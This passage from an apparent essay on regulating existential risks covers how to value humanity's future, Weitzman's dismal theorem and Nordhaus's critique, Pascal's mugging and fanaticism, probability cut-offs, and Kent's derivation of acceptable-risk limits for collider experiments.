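In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. In a population of 8 billion, the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first, but the first would leave survivors who could eventually rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Parfit thought utilitarians would agree with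 him because of the happiness lost, and people who care most about science, art and moral progress would agree because so much of all three might still lie ahead.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the present population. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then has an expected loss of ten million lives, compared with eight lives if only people alive today are counted.

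This figure depends on the assumption that if humanity escapes one disaster, it will escape all the others. Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries, enough for some 60 billion lives at today's population. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. The total could approach 10¹⁶ only if the risk dropped almost to zero and stayed there. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom*, extinction risk always makes people more impatient, because they have reason to consume before the disaster comes. The more other dangers a society faces, the less it gains from removing any one of them.

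Discounting can also reduce the value placed on the future. Economists often discount future income by 3 to 5% a year. If a regulator discounted lives at 5%, an unending future with a steady population would count for no more than about twenty years of the present population. Leigh points out in his Australian Treasury lecture that one life today would then outweigh eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Few people would accept that, but Bostrom's number depends on a discount rate of almost exactly zero.

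### Person-affecting and impersonal views

Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people who would never exist because of a catastrophe. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or will exist regardless of the decision, and someone who never exists has not lost anything. On an impersonal view, the absence of good lives is a loss even though nobody suffers it.

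On a strict person-affecting view, a disaster that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of humanity. There is still strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill eight billion people and end whatever hopes they had for their descendants. But the size of the loss stays roughly in line with the number of deaths, while on an impersonal view it could be a million times greater.

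The person-affecting view fits the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children just because the children would be happy. But Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value, and he notes that people talk of being good ancestors. Impersonal views also have a problem, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. If the value of a population is its size multiplied by its average wellbeing, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

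Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this by counting a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) favours this approach and notes that it reduces the weight of catastrophes. If future lives would average 10 units of wellbeing and the threshold is 9, each life contributes 1 unit, so the lost future is worth a tenth of what a simple total would give. A threshold of 11 would mean that a longer future makes things worse. Counting animals adds more uncertainty. Leigh cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, in which case the value of human survival might depend on whether people eventually help them.

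A regulator who is unsure which of these views is right cannot reach a compromise by averaging them. Even if she gives Bostrom's figure a weight of only 1%, the result is still more than ten thousand times the present population and would determine her decision in every case, which critics would call fanaticism.

### How quickly losses grow as people get poorer

Economists usually approach the problem through consumption. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and they describe how much more with a utility function. The commonest kind has constant relative risk aversion:

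U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or U(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here c is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and η (eta) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Marginal utility, the utility added by an extra unit of consumption, is c^(−η). At half of today's consumption, an extra dollar is worth twice as much as it is today if η is 1 and four times as much if η is 2.

With log utility, where η is 1, each successive halving of consumption lowers utility by the same amount, about 0.7 units. With η at 2, the first halving lowers it by 1 unit, the second by 2 and the third by 4. In both cases the total loss grows without limit as consumption nears zero, though much faster when η is 2. With η at 0.5, each halving lowers utility by less than the one before, and losing all consumption lowers it by only 2 units.

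Log utility has no ceiling, so enough extra wealth can make up for almost any risk. Coefficients above one give utility a ceiling. With η at 2, for example, even infinite wealth adds only 1 unit to today's utility. A bounded utility function has a floor as well as a ceiling, and none of these functions has a floor.

Models of extinction usually set the utility of death at zero and add a constant for the value of being alive. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary for non-economists of Jones's work on AI, describes two versions that cap the value of a year of life. A year of life now is worth six times today's annual consumption, and however rich people become, its value never exceeds 7 times today's consumption in one version or 6.5 times in the other. Because extra wealth adds so little, people should risk much less for it. Jones finds that society would accept a 33% risk of extinction in return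 for AI-driven growth under log utility, but 2% or less when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or 3.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found a similar dependence when they asked what society would pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. With log utility, society would pay at least 70% of its consumption every year. They did not calculate a figure for higher coefficients, because society would then either refuse to build the technology or give up nearly everything to make it safe. Their figure is much higher than Jones's, partly because they assume that the alternative to extinction is an indefinitely long and prosperous life.

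### The dismal theorem

In these models the modeller supplies the probability of extinction. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a very large loss can also come from not knowing how bad things could get. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, asks how much consumption society should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The answer is the average of future marginal utility over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor β:

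E[M] = β × E[c^(−η)]

The guaranteed unit is worth most in the worst futures, so those futures count for more in the average. Economists usually assume that logarithmic consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known spread. Under this assumption, disasters are so improbable that the average is finite.

Weitzman instead treated the spread, or scale, as unknown. His example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered 2 to 4.5°C likely but could not exclude much higher values. A researcher has to estimate such a scale from a finite number of observations, which include few or no disasters, so she should still give some small probability to a scale much larger than her best estimate.

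When she averages over all the scales that might be true, the bell curve becomes a Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. With ten observations, the chance of a result that falls below the mean by ten times the estimated spread is about 1 in 1.3 million. Under a bell curve with that spread, it would be about 1 in 10²³. Weitzman noted that the ratio of the fat-tailed probability to the thin-tailed one grows without limit further out in the tail.

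A bell curve can underestimate how often extreme disasters happen. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, describes a bell curve fitted to American hurricane damage. By that curve, one storm in a hundred should cause more than $31.1 billion of damage, but three of the last 71 did.

The theorem then depends on whether the probability of a disaster falls faster than its harm grows. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the probability in a fat tail shrinks like one over a power of the distance fallen. Marginal utility grows exponentially with that distance, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. With ten observations, a coefficient of 2 and a modest spread, the contribution of worse futures shrinks at first and starts to grow only when consumption is well under 1% of today's. It then keeps growing, so the average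 is infinite. More observations move this turning point to even lower consumption but don't remove it.

Weitzman proved the same result for almost any distribution with an unknown scale, provided people are at all averse to risk. He called it the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should pay nearly any price to protect itself against catastrophe.

### A price for civilisation

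Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman introduced a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die and utility stops falling. He derived it from λ (lambda), the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life divided by yearly consumption, and Weitzman took it to be about 100. If η is 2, D is about 1% of today's consumption. But the loss here is everyone's, so he wanted λ to represent something like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it", which might be much higher. He thought nobody could hope to estimate it more accurately than to within a factor of ten.

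The table uses his formula to show how much depends on that choice.

| λ, in years of consumption per person | Lowest possible consumption, compared with today | Value of an extra unit there, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 million times |

Enough data will make the worst futures too improbable to matter for any fixed λ, the value placed on civilisation, but a high enough λ will make them dominate for any fixed amount of data. A regulator with little evidence and a vague idea of what civilisation is worth therefore cannot tell whether those futures are negligible or dominant.

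Putting a value on the loss of everything raises ethical problems as well as technical ones, according to the philosopher David Frank. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (2017), he asks whether it is legitimate to derive the value from the risks people take in daily life, and whether a civilisation is worth only the sum of its members' lives. He also describes how the economist Simon Dietz avoided the question by running a fat-tailed climate model in which people could never lose more than 99% of their consumption. For a world that stabilises its greenhouse gases, Dietz estimated the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $224 and $378, depending on the discount rate and the coefficient of risk aversion. The American government had estimated about $43 using the same model, though with different discounting. Including catastrophes raised the estimate several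 times over, but ordinary economic assumptions still mattered, whereas Weitzman had suggested that catastrophes might make them irrelevant.

### Nordhaus's asteroid

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected to the theorem's assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that an asteroid might destroy the Earth and that people could deflect it for $10 trillion. If utility has no lower bound, society should pay however small the danger is, whether one in 10 billion or one in 10^1,000,000. At one in 10 billion, the spending would save less than one expected life among people now alive. Societies do not behave like this, and Nordhaus concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

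He also argues that the theorem applies only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. To see how fat real tails are, he collected declines in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. From the shape of that tail, he calculated that the coefficient of risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is above the level normally observed. This evidence is more useful for national disasters than global ones, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours, receive aid or send refugees abroad, options a ruined planet would not have. The most extreme declines in his data also came from a single country, Liberia, and had a fatter tail than the rest.

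Nordhaus's third criticism is that Weitzman's original model contains a valuation of the future but no choice between policies. If some asteroids are too large for anyone to deflect, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on deflection. The tail relevant to a decision consists of the disasters that the decision can prevent or cause.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of these arguments in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that a modeller can easily remove the infinity by putting a floor under utility or cutting off the distribution, but the result then depends on where she puts the floor or the cut, and she has almost no evidence for that choice. Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible disasters. Weitzman counted only about half a dozen serious candidates besides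 climate change, including pandemics, strangelets and runaway computer systems, and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate.

He compared the dispute to advice about fire insurance. One expert tells a homeowner that she doesn't need it because houses like hers rarely burn down, and an equally credible expert says she does. She shouldn't toss a coin to decide, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than buying insurance she never uses. The same asymmetry favours the fat-tailed model, even if a regulator thinks each model is equally likely to be right. But a homeowner knows roughly what her house is worth and what the insurance costs, whereas Weitzman admitted that fat tails favour stronger action on climate but don't show how much stronger it should be.

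### Bounded people and an unbounded society

The economist Antony Millner thinks the objection about policy is weaker than it looks. Society could escape the infinity by putting aside a finite amount of consumption that was certain to reach the future, since people would then never have to live on nothing. Cutting emissions gives no such guarantee. In a model where cuts make extreme warming less likely but cannot rule it out, Millner found that the expected loss stays finite only if:

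g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Here g measures how fast the probability of extreme warming falls as the temperature rises, and γ (gamma) measures how steeply damage rises with temperature. If g is 2, as in one climate study, and γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's model, η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of damage, η must be below about 1.15. Many economists set η at 2, which makes the result infinite again.

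However, Millner accepts the objection to the utility function. He suggests a function that resembles the standard one at ordinary incomes but has a floor at zero consumption. How far it avoids the problem depends on a parameter, ν (nu). In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of a guaranteed future unit by a factor of about a hundred million, and raising it further hardly changes the result. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative, so nobody can yet say whether real preferences are in the safe range.

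Even if everyone's utility has a floor, the total for society may not. Millner imagines people who consume the same amount but differ in their aversion to catastrophe, φ (phi). Each has the utility function U = −(v + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption as a fraction of today's and v is a small positive number. If v is 0.1, the floor is −10 for someone with φ = 1, −100,000 for φ = 5 and −10²⁰ for φ = 20. Each step up in φ makes the floor ten times lower. If the number of people shrinks by a factor of only 2.7 per step, total utility is negative infinity at zero consumption. In this example, it is already negative infinity when consumption falls below about 27% of today's.

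A planner therefore cannot argue, as Nordhaus does, that society's valuation of total catastrophe must be modest because most people would pay little to deflect an asteroid. But Millner's example requires a population in which aversion has no upper limit. In a real population of eight billion, aversion has a maximum, so the total valuation would be finite, though a handful of people would contribute nearly all of it. The result also depends on how the planner compares one person's utility with another's. If she rescaled each person's utility to run from zero to one, no small group could dominate the total.

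### From a valuation to a decision

Other economists have calculated how much a cut-off can change the result. In one calculation that Conte and Kelly describe, society should pay 10% of its consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can never fall below 0.5% of today's level, but 99% if it can fall to a ten-millionth of today's level. In another, the answer stayed between 3 and 5% whether the hottest possible outcome was 20 or 50°C of warming, but that model assumed that 11°C would reduce economic output by only a fifth.

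A decision can be clear even if we don't know exactly how much to value what could be lost. Conte and Kelly note that, in Nordhaus's model, eliminating all carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output. If society should pay at least that much, the policy is the same whether the most it should pay is 10% of output or 99%.

The dismal theorem is less useful for an experiment that will either do no harm or kill everyone, because there is no range of intermediate disasters to estimate. Treating extinction as zero consumption also brings back the infinite loss that Johnson found in the collider case. Zero consumption describes extinction poorly anyway, since it represents living people with nothing to live on, and extinction leaves no people. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to reduce consumption to zero in a model without changing the population. If the loss consists of deaths and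 missing future lives, it may be enormous, but it is finite if the future is finite.

For a project with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the regulator can therefore begin with the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, or $80 billion at the American rate. If the benefits are worth less than that, the project is unjustified even when only living people count, and she need not settle whether future people count too. If the benefits are worth more, her judgment may depend on her view of the future. Assuming six more centuries of dangerous history adds 60,000 lives to the expected loss, while using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives adds ten billion.

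## Deciding which remote possibilities to ignore

If the regulator values the future at 10¹⁶ lives, a story about the end of the world that has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true still carries an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Anyone who wants to stop a bridge, a vaccine or a telescope then only has to invent a way it might kill everyone. If the regulator replies that the story is a thousand times less likely, the objector can suppose that the future holds a thousand times more people. The regulator needs a reason to ignore such stories that doesn't also lead her to ignore real dangers.

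### When bare possibility is enough

Some versions of the precautionary principle require no evidence of danger. According to *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how well people must understand the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what to do. Under what Manson called the "catastrophe principle", people must apply the remedy if the activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe.

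Manson's objection resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe as a form of insurance. Precautions have the same problem. Suppose the regulator bans a collider because it might make a killer strangelet. Physicists might have learned something from the collider that would later have saved humanity, in which case the ban is the fatal mistake. Under the catastrophe principle, she must both ban the collider and guard against the ban. She could ask which catastrophe is more likely, but then she would no longer be acting on bare possibility.

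Turner and Hartzell accept this objection and doubt that a stricter knowledge condition can repair the principle. If the regulator requires only a little evidence of a threat, the invented stories would qualify again, and if she requires a lot, the principle applies only after scientists have largely established the danger, although its supporters wanted it for cases where they had not. She also has to choose preventive measures, which is harder the less anyone understands about how the activity causes harm, and someone can nearly always think of one more safeguard. The Rio wording limits this by asking for "cost-effective" measures, but finding those requires the kind of cost-benefit analysis that the principle's supporters distrust.

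A threshold of evidence can exclude a story that has no evidence behind it, even if the threshold is rough and a little arbitrary. So it seems too pessimistic to suspect that the precautionary principle is plausible only as long as it stays vague.

### Tests of plausibility

Several philosophers have proposed such thresholds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of maximin that applies only to "realistic" outcomes. Henry Shue calls for an "anti-paranoia requirement", under which people must understand the mechanism that would cause the loss and the conditions for that mechanism must be building up. If a threat meets this requirement, the loss would be massive, and the cost of prevention is not excessive, he thinks society should act even when nobody can give a precise probability. Boyer-Kassem discusses a similar rule in *Is the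 Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, which applies when a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leads from an activity to a catastrophe.

The 1942 fear of igniting the atmosphere largely passes Shue's test. Physicists understood how heat might make nitrogen fuse, and they were building a bomb that would supply the heat. The danger turned out not to exist, but they had good reason to investigate it.

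The fear that 5G telephone networks will ruin people's health does not pass the threshold. The harm would be enormous, since billions of people use telephones, but nobody has a credible scientific account of how the signals would cause it. The size of the feared harm cannot make up for this, because a horrible enough story would then need no evidence at all. Once a threat has passed the threshold, a regulator can reasonably demand less evidence the worse the outcome would be. Opponents of solar geoengineering, for example, would first have to give good grounds for taking a catastrophe seriously, and after that even limited evidence might justify holding the technology back.

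Evidence that passes the threshold may still be unreliable. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that an experiment will start a runaway reaction, and the regulator thinks the model has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If she has no other reason to expect the reaction, her doubt reduces the 10% to 0.1%. Ord and colleagues showed that doubting a safety report instead raises the estimated risk, because the report's reassurance might be wrong. If scientists can say only that the chance lies between 0.001% and 10%, and every value in that range is credible, a precautionary regulator plans for 10%.

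These tests depend on current science, so before the discovery of radioactivity they would have excluded its dangers. They also fail to exclude some very improbable dangers. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as that it fits with other knowledge or resembles past events. He adds that people may find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. Killer strangelets are an example, since physicists could state exactly what would have to be true for one to form. For dangers like these, the regulator has to ask whether a probability can be too small to matter.

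### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, poses this question in a dialogue between Pascal and a stranger who wants his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility, and he counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. The stranger says he will use magic to repay Pascal with extra days of life. In the passage quoted in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the money is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the stranger will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, so the stranger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected return is then 100 days for the one he gives up, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics.

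Pascal could have answered that bigger promises are less believable. If a promise of ten times as many days is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. This is a sensible response to strangers, who can name any number they like, but it is weaker when the large numbers have some independent support. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the stranger asks for a pint of beer in a present-day pub and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, together with a minute chance that everyday actions affect it. The regulator is in a similar position, because the estimate that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years was not invented to persuade her.

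Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines the general problem. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that:

a chance ε of V (and otherwise nothing) is better than v for certain

In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. By expected value, it is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

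Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he gives it little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that 1% is negligible, but they are less useful for a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because people have no experience to check either the intuition or the calculation against.

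### The devil's 50,000 trades

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one worth a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each looks well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket worth 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

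Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles with tiny chances of enormous gains must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They point out that the same trilemma arises for harms, which is the version a regulator faces.

| Kind of theory | Verdict on the devil's trades | Verdict on disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | The last ticket is better than the first | A great harm for certain is better than a minute chance of a large enough disaster |
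| Timid | At some point, no increase in the years makes up for a slight fall in probability | At some point, a slightly lower probability is worth having even if the disaster becomes vastly larger |
| Non-transitive | Every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first | Every step makes things worse, but the last prospect is not worse than the first |

Anyone can sway a reckless regulator by claiming that enough is at stake, and infinite stakes make this problem worse. If she prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently long future to any fixed benefit, she must also prefer the same tiny chance of an endless future. Any non-zero probability of destroying an infinite future then outweighs every finite benefit, as in Johnson's collider calculation, and she can hardly ever put that probability at exactly zero because the argument for doing so might be flawed.

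Recklessness also causes problems in gambles that have no largest prize. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The player would therefore prefer to give back any prize she wins and play again.

Timid theories also have problems. Suppose one ranks a given chance of creating n lives at least as high as a chance a trillionth smaller of creating a trillion times as many. Beckstead and Thomas then suppose that most of the original chance concerns n lives in a distant galaxy, whose existence we cannot affect. We then choose only between creating n lives with a minute probability and creating a trillion times as many with a probability a trillion times greater. The second option is obviously better, but the timid theory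 does not rank it higher, because of the possible lives in the distant galaxy.

Wilkinson reaches a similar result using the example of ancient Egypt. If value has a ceiling, the good a project can still do depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and therefore on how well life went for the Egyptians. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends the argument against two later critics.

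He also presents a dilemma about scale. Someone who prefers saving one life for certain to a 90% chance of saving two should presumably prefer saving a million for certain to a 90% chance of saving two million. If she rejects fanaticism, she must either give up this consistency or accept a sharp break at some probability between zero and one. With a probability just below the break, saving any number of lives would be no better than a trivial benefit with an imperceptibly higher probability.

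For disasters, timidity requires a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up. Such a limit also encourages reckless gambling once losses are large. If losing eight billion lives is 99.9% as bad as anything could be, a 99% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is better than losing eight billion for certain.

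These are serious objections to timidity as a complete theory of value, but they matter less to a regulator if the stakes are finite. With at most 10¹⁶ lives to lose, the devil can offer only sixteen tenfold trades starting from a single life, and the probability is still above 98% after the last one. If each trade cuts the probability by 0.1%, he would need about 20,700 trades to bring it down to one in a billion, and the number of lives could grow by an average of only 0.18% per trade. Refusing one of those trades doesn't seem unreasonable. The paradox depends on payoffs that can grow forever, so it returns if the regulator gives any weight to an infinite future.

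### Setting a cut-off

The oldest proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Smith argues that any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error, because people have limited time and cannot compute probabilities with unlimited precision. If they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin too, so the cut-off could double, triple and keep growing until people could ignore every outcome.

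Monton's argument rests on the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson answers that moral decisions do form a long series, because countless people make them. That is a fair answer for charity, but a much weaker one for permits that risk total loss, because the first such loss ends the series.

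A cut-off also gives different results depending on how someone describes the danger. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, but the disaster could begin in any of 10,000 equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so a regulator with a cut-off of 1 in a million could dismiss them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix that uses the total probability of an outcome at least that bad. But they note that the cut-off is still very sharp. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it.

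Risks can also be divided over time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers a driver who ignores any risk below one in a billion. If wearing a seatbelt for one mile reduces her chance of death by less than that, she leaves it off. She repeats this reasoning every mile and drives 500 miles without it, though she would have worn it if she had considered the whole journey. A developer could deliberately do the same with a cut-off of one in a million. He could split a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe into a thousand stages, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, and every stage would fall below the cut-off.

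*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes adding up the risk and choosing a policy for the total. For example, the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is high enough to justify wearing a seatbelt. This works well for a single project or one laboratory's whole programme, but it is less clear where the adding should stop. If the regulator adds up everything humanity will do this century, the total may be near Ord's estimate of one in six. Then no contribution is too small to count, even though the cut-off was meant to let the regulator ignore very small risks.

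Other philosophers question whether one theory has to cover every case. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theory with classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people may sometimes set such theories aside without being irrational. This approach is attractive, and probably close to what most regulators already do. Physicists can calculate where classical mechanics fails because they have relativity, but nobody has a better theory that shows where expected value starts to fail, so the regulator would still have to use judgment to decide when to set it aside.

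### A limit on the price of precaution

A regulator who takes a remote danger seriously must also decide how long to investigate it. In most decisions, acting eventually matters more than learning more. Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that this point never seems to arrive when the harm is total, because nothing else is as important as being sure. Every imagined catastrophe could then absorb all available money and effort, like a black hole. He thinks people who urge action on existential risks should explain where to stop, or else explain why they don't also follow Pascal's advice to attend mass.

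Munthe doesn't think a probability cut-off can settle which remote possibilities to ignore. To choose a cut-off that isn't arbitrary, a regulator would already have to know how much effort an uncertain danger deserves, which is the question the cut-off was meant to answer. He proposes limiting the "price of precaution" instead, meaning the direct cost of investigation, any risks the investigation creates, and the benefits lost through delay.

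Suppose there are ten options, from using a technology at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If an option in the middle is "good enough", it is irresponsible to do less research than that, and what is lost by doing more becomes hard to justify. The right amount of research depends partly on the alternatives. For a disease with no treatment, it makes sense to try a new drug after fairly little testing, but if a decent treatment exists, patients can wait for more.

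"Good enough" is hard to define. If it means a compromise among the available options, a threat of extinction will push the compromise towards spending everything to avoid it. Munthe therefore prefers a fixed standard, under which society would not close its public services or give up on clean water to escape meteorites by moving to other stars. He admits that he cannot say where that standard lies.

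Munthe is slightly more hopeful about a practical solution, which is to set an end point and stopping conditions before the investigation begins. People are reluctant to start vague, open-ended projects, and they tend to continue those they have started. For example, a regulator could announce that a review will take eighteen months, that the laboratory must supply two independent safety arguments, and that she will then decide on the evidence she has. Munthe accepts that such a time limit would be partly arbitrary. It keeps the investigation of one remote danger from using up all the available time and resources, but it doesn't settle what she should decide at the end.

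### Where real technologies fall

The probabilities in these puzzles are far smaller than most of those in real disputes. Pascal gives the stranger one chance in 10¹⁶, and Wilkinson's donor may have a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Beckstead and Thomas use an illustrative cut-off of 1 in 100,000. If an expert puts the chance of disaster from AI at 10%, that estimate is ten thousand times higher than the cut-off. The estimate covers the technology as a whole, and a single licence may change the risk by much less, but a regulator who applied the cut-off to each licence separately would be making the driver's mistake.

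A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would exclude collider risks, which can be about one in a million after allowing for the chance that the safety argument is flawed. But a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so that cut-off is too high for an action that could kill everyone. One in a trillion would be easier to defend, since the expected loss at that level is less than a hundredth of a death among people now alive. It would keep colliders under review and still exclude Pascal's stranger.

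The regulator's reasons for dismissing a wild story might be flawed too, and she can't be sure of them to within one in a trillion. But she can still use Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle. If she has no evidence for the story, she has no more reason to believe that permission would cause the catastrophe than that refusal would. Doubts about a collider's safety report are different, because any danger missing from the report would come from the collider itself.

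Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it is hard to find a rule that excludes the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also excluding seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to put extinction risk ahead of everything else even when the chance of preventing extinction is one in a quadrillion. The estimate of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk is as reliable as the probability itself. The estimate of ten billion expected future lives also depends on humanity having a very long future. If the chance of that is minute, a regulator who lets the larger figure decide is reasoning much like Pascal in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, who hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of a vast reward.

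## Setting a maximum acceptable probability

A regulator who has estimated the danger and put a rough value on the loss still needs an acceptable-risk limit, the highest probability of total loss at which she may permit an action. When Kent looked into the collider debate, he found that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. He derives his own limits from risks that societies already refuse to accept, and they are so strict that it isn't clear anyone could apply them.

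### From 120 deaths to one in 10²²

Dar and colleagues had put the chance of a strangelet disaster over the ten-year life of RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. The true figure may well be zero, but anyone who thinks the bound is reassuring by itself has to be comfortable with 120. The most cautious of Jaffe and colleagues' revised bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. (Early versions of Kent's paper doubled the probability behind this second figure. He corrected it in 2015 after Johnson, the law professor, queried it.)

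Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A 2 in 100 million risk is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent defends the multiplication with the standard assumptions that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that a gamble is at least as bad as suffering its average result for certain (risk aversion). Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent guesses that most people would set the acceptable number of certain deaths from RHIC below about ten, and he thinks it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment sure to kill 120. To call the risk negligible, a laboratory would have to show that expected deaths are well below one, so the probability must be well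 below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

He gets a much lower limit from an existing safety rule. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board issued guidance on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. Operators had to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and to go on reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. The Board also set a separate limit of 1 in a million a year for rare natural events that could cause severe injuries. An accident of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as a representative number. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for killing everyone is:

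10⁻⁶ per year × (5 / 6,000,000,000) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Counting future lives lowers the limit again. Kent supposes that Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number he starts from, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year. He admits that this step is controversial. The Board required equal protection for people living at any time in the future, but that protects people who will exist and might be poisoned, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing. The step also assumes that humanity escapes every other danger. If humanity can expect only six more centuries, counting future lives lowers the limit about tenfold, to 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

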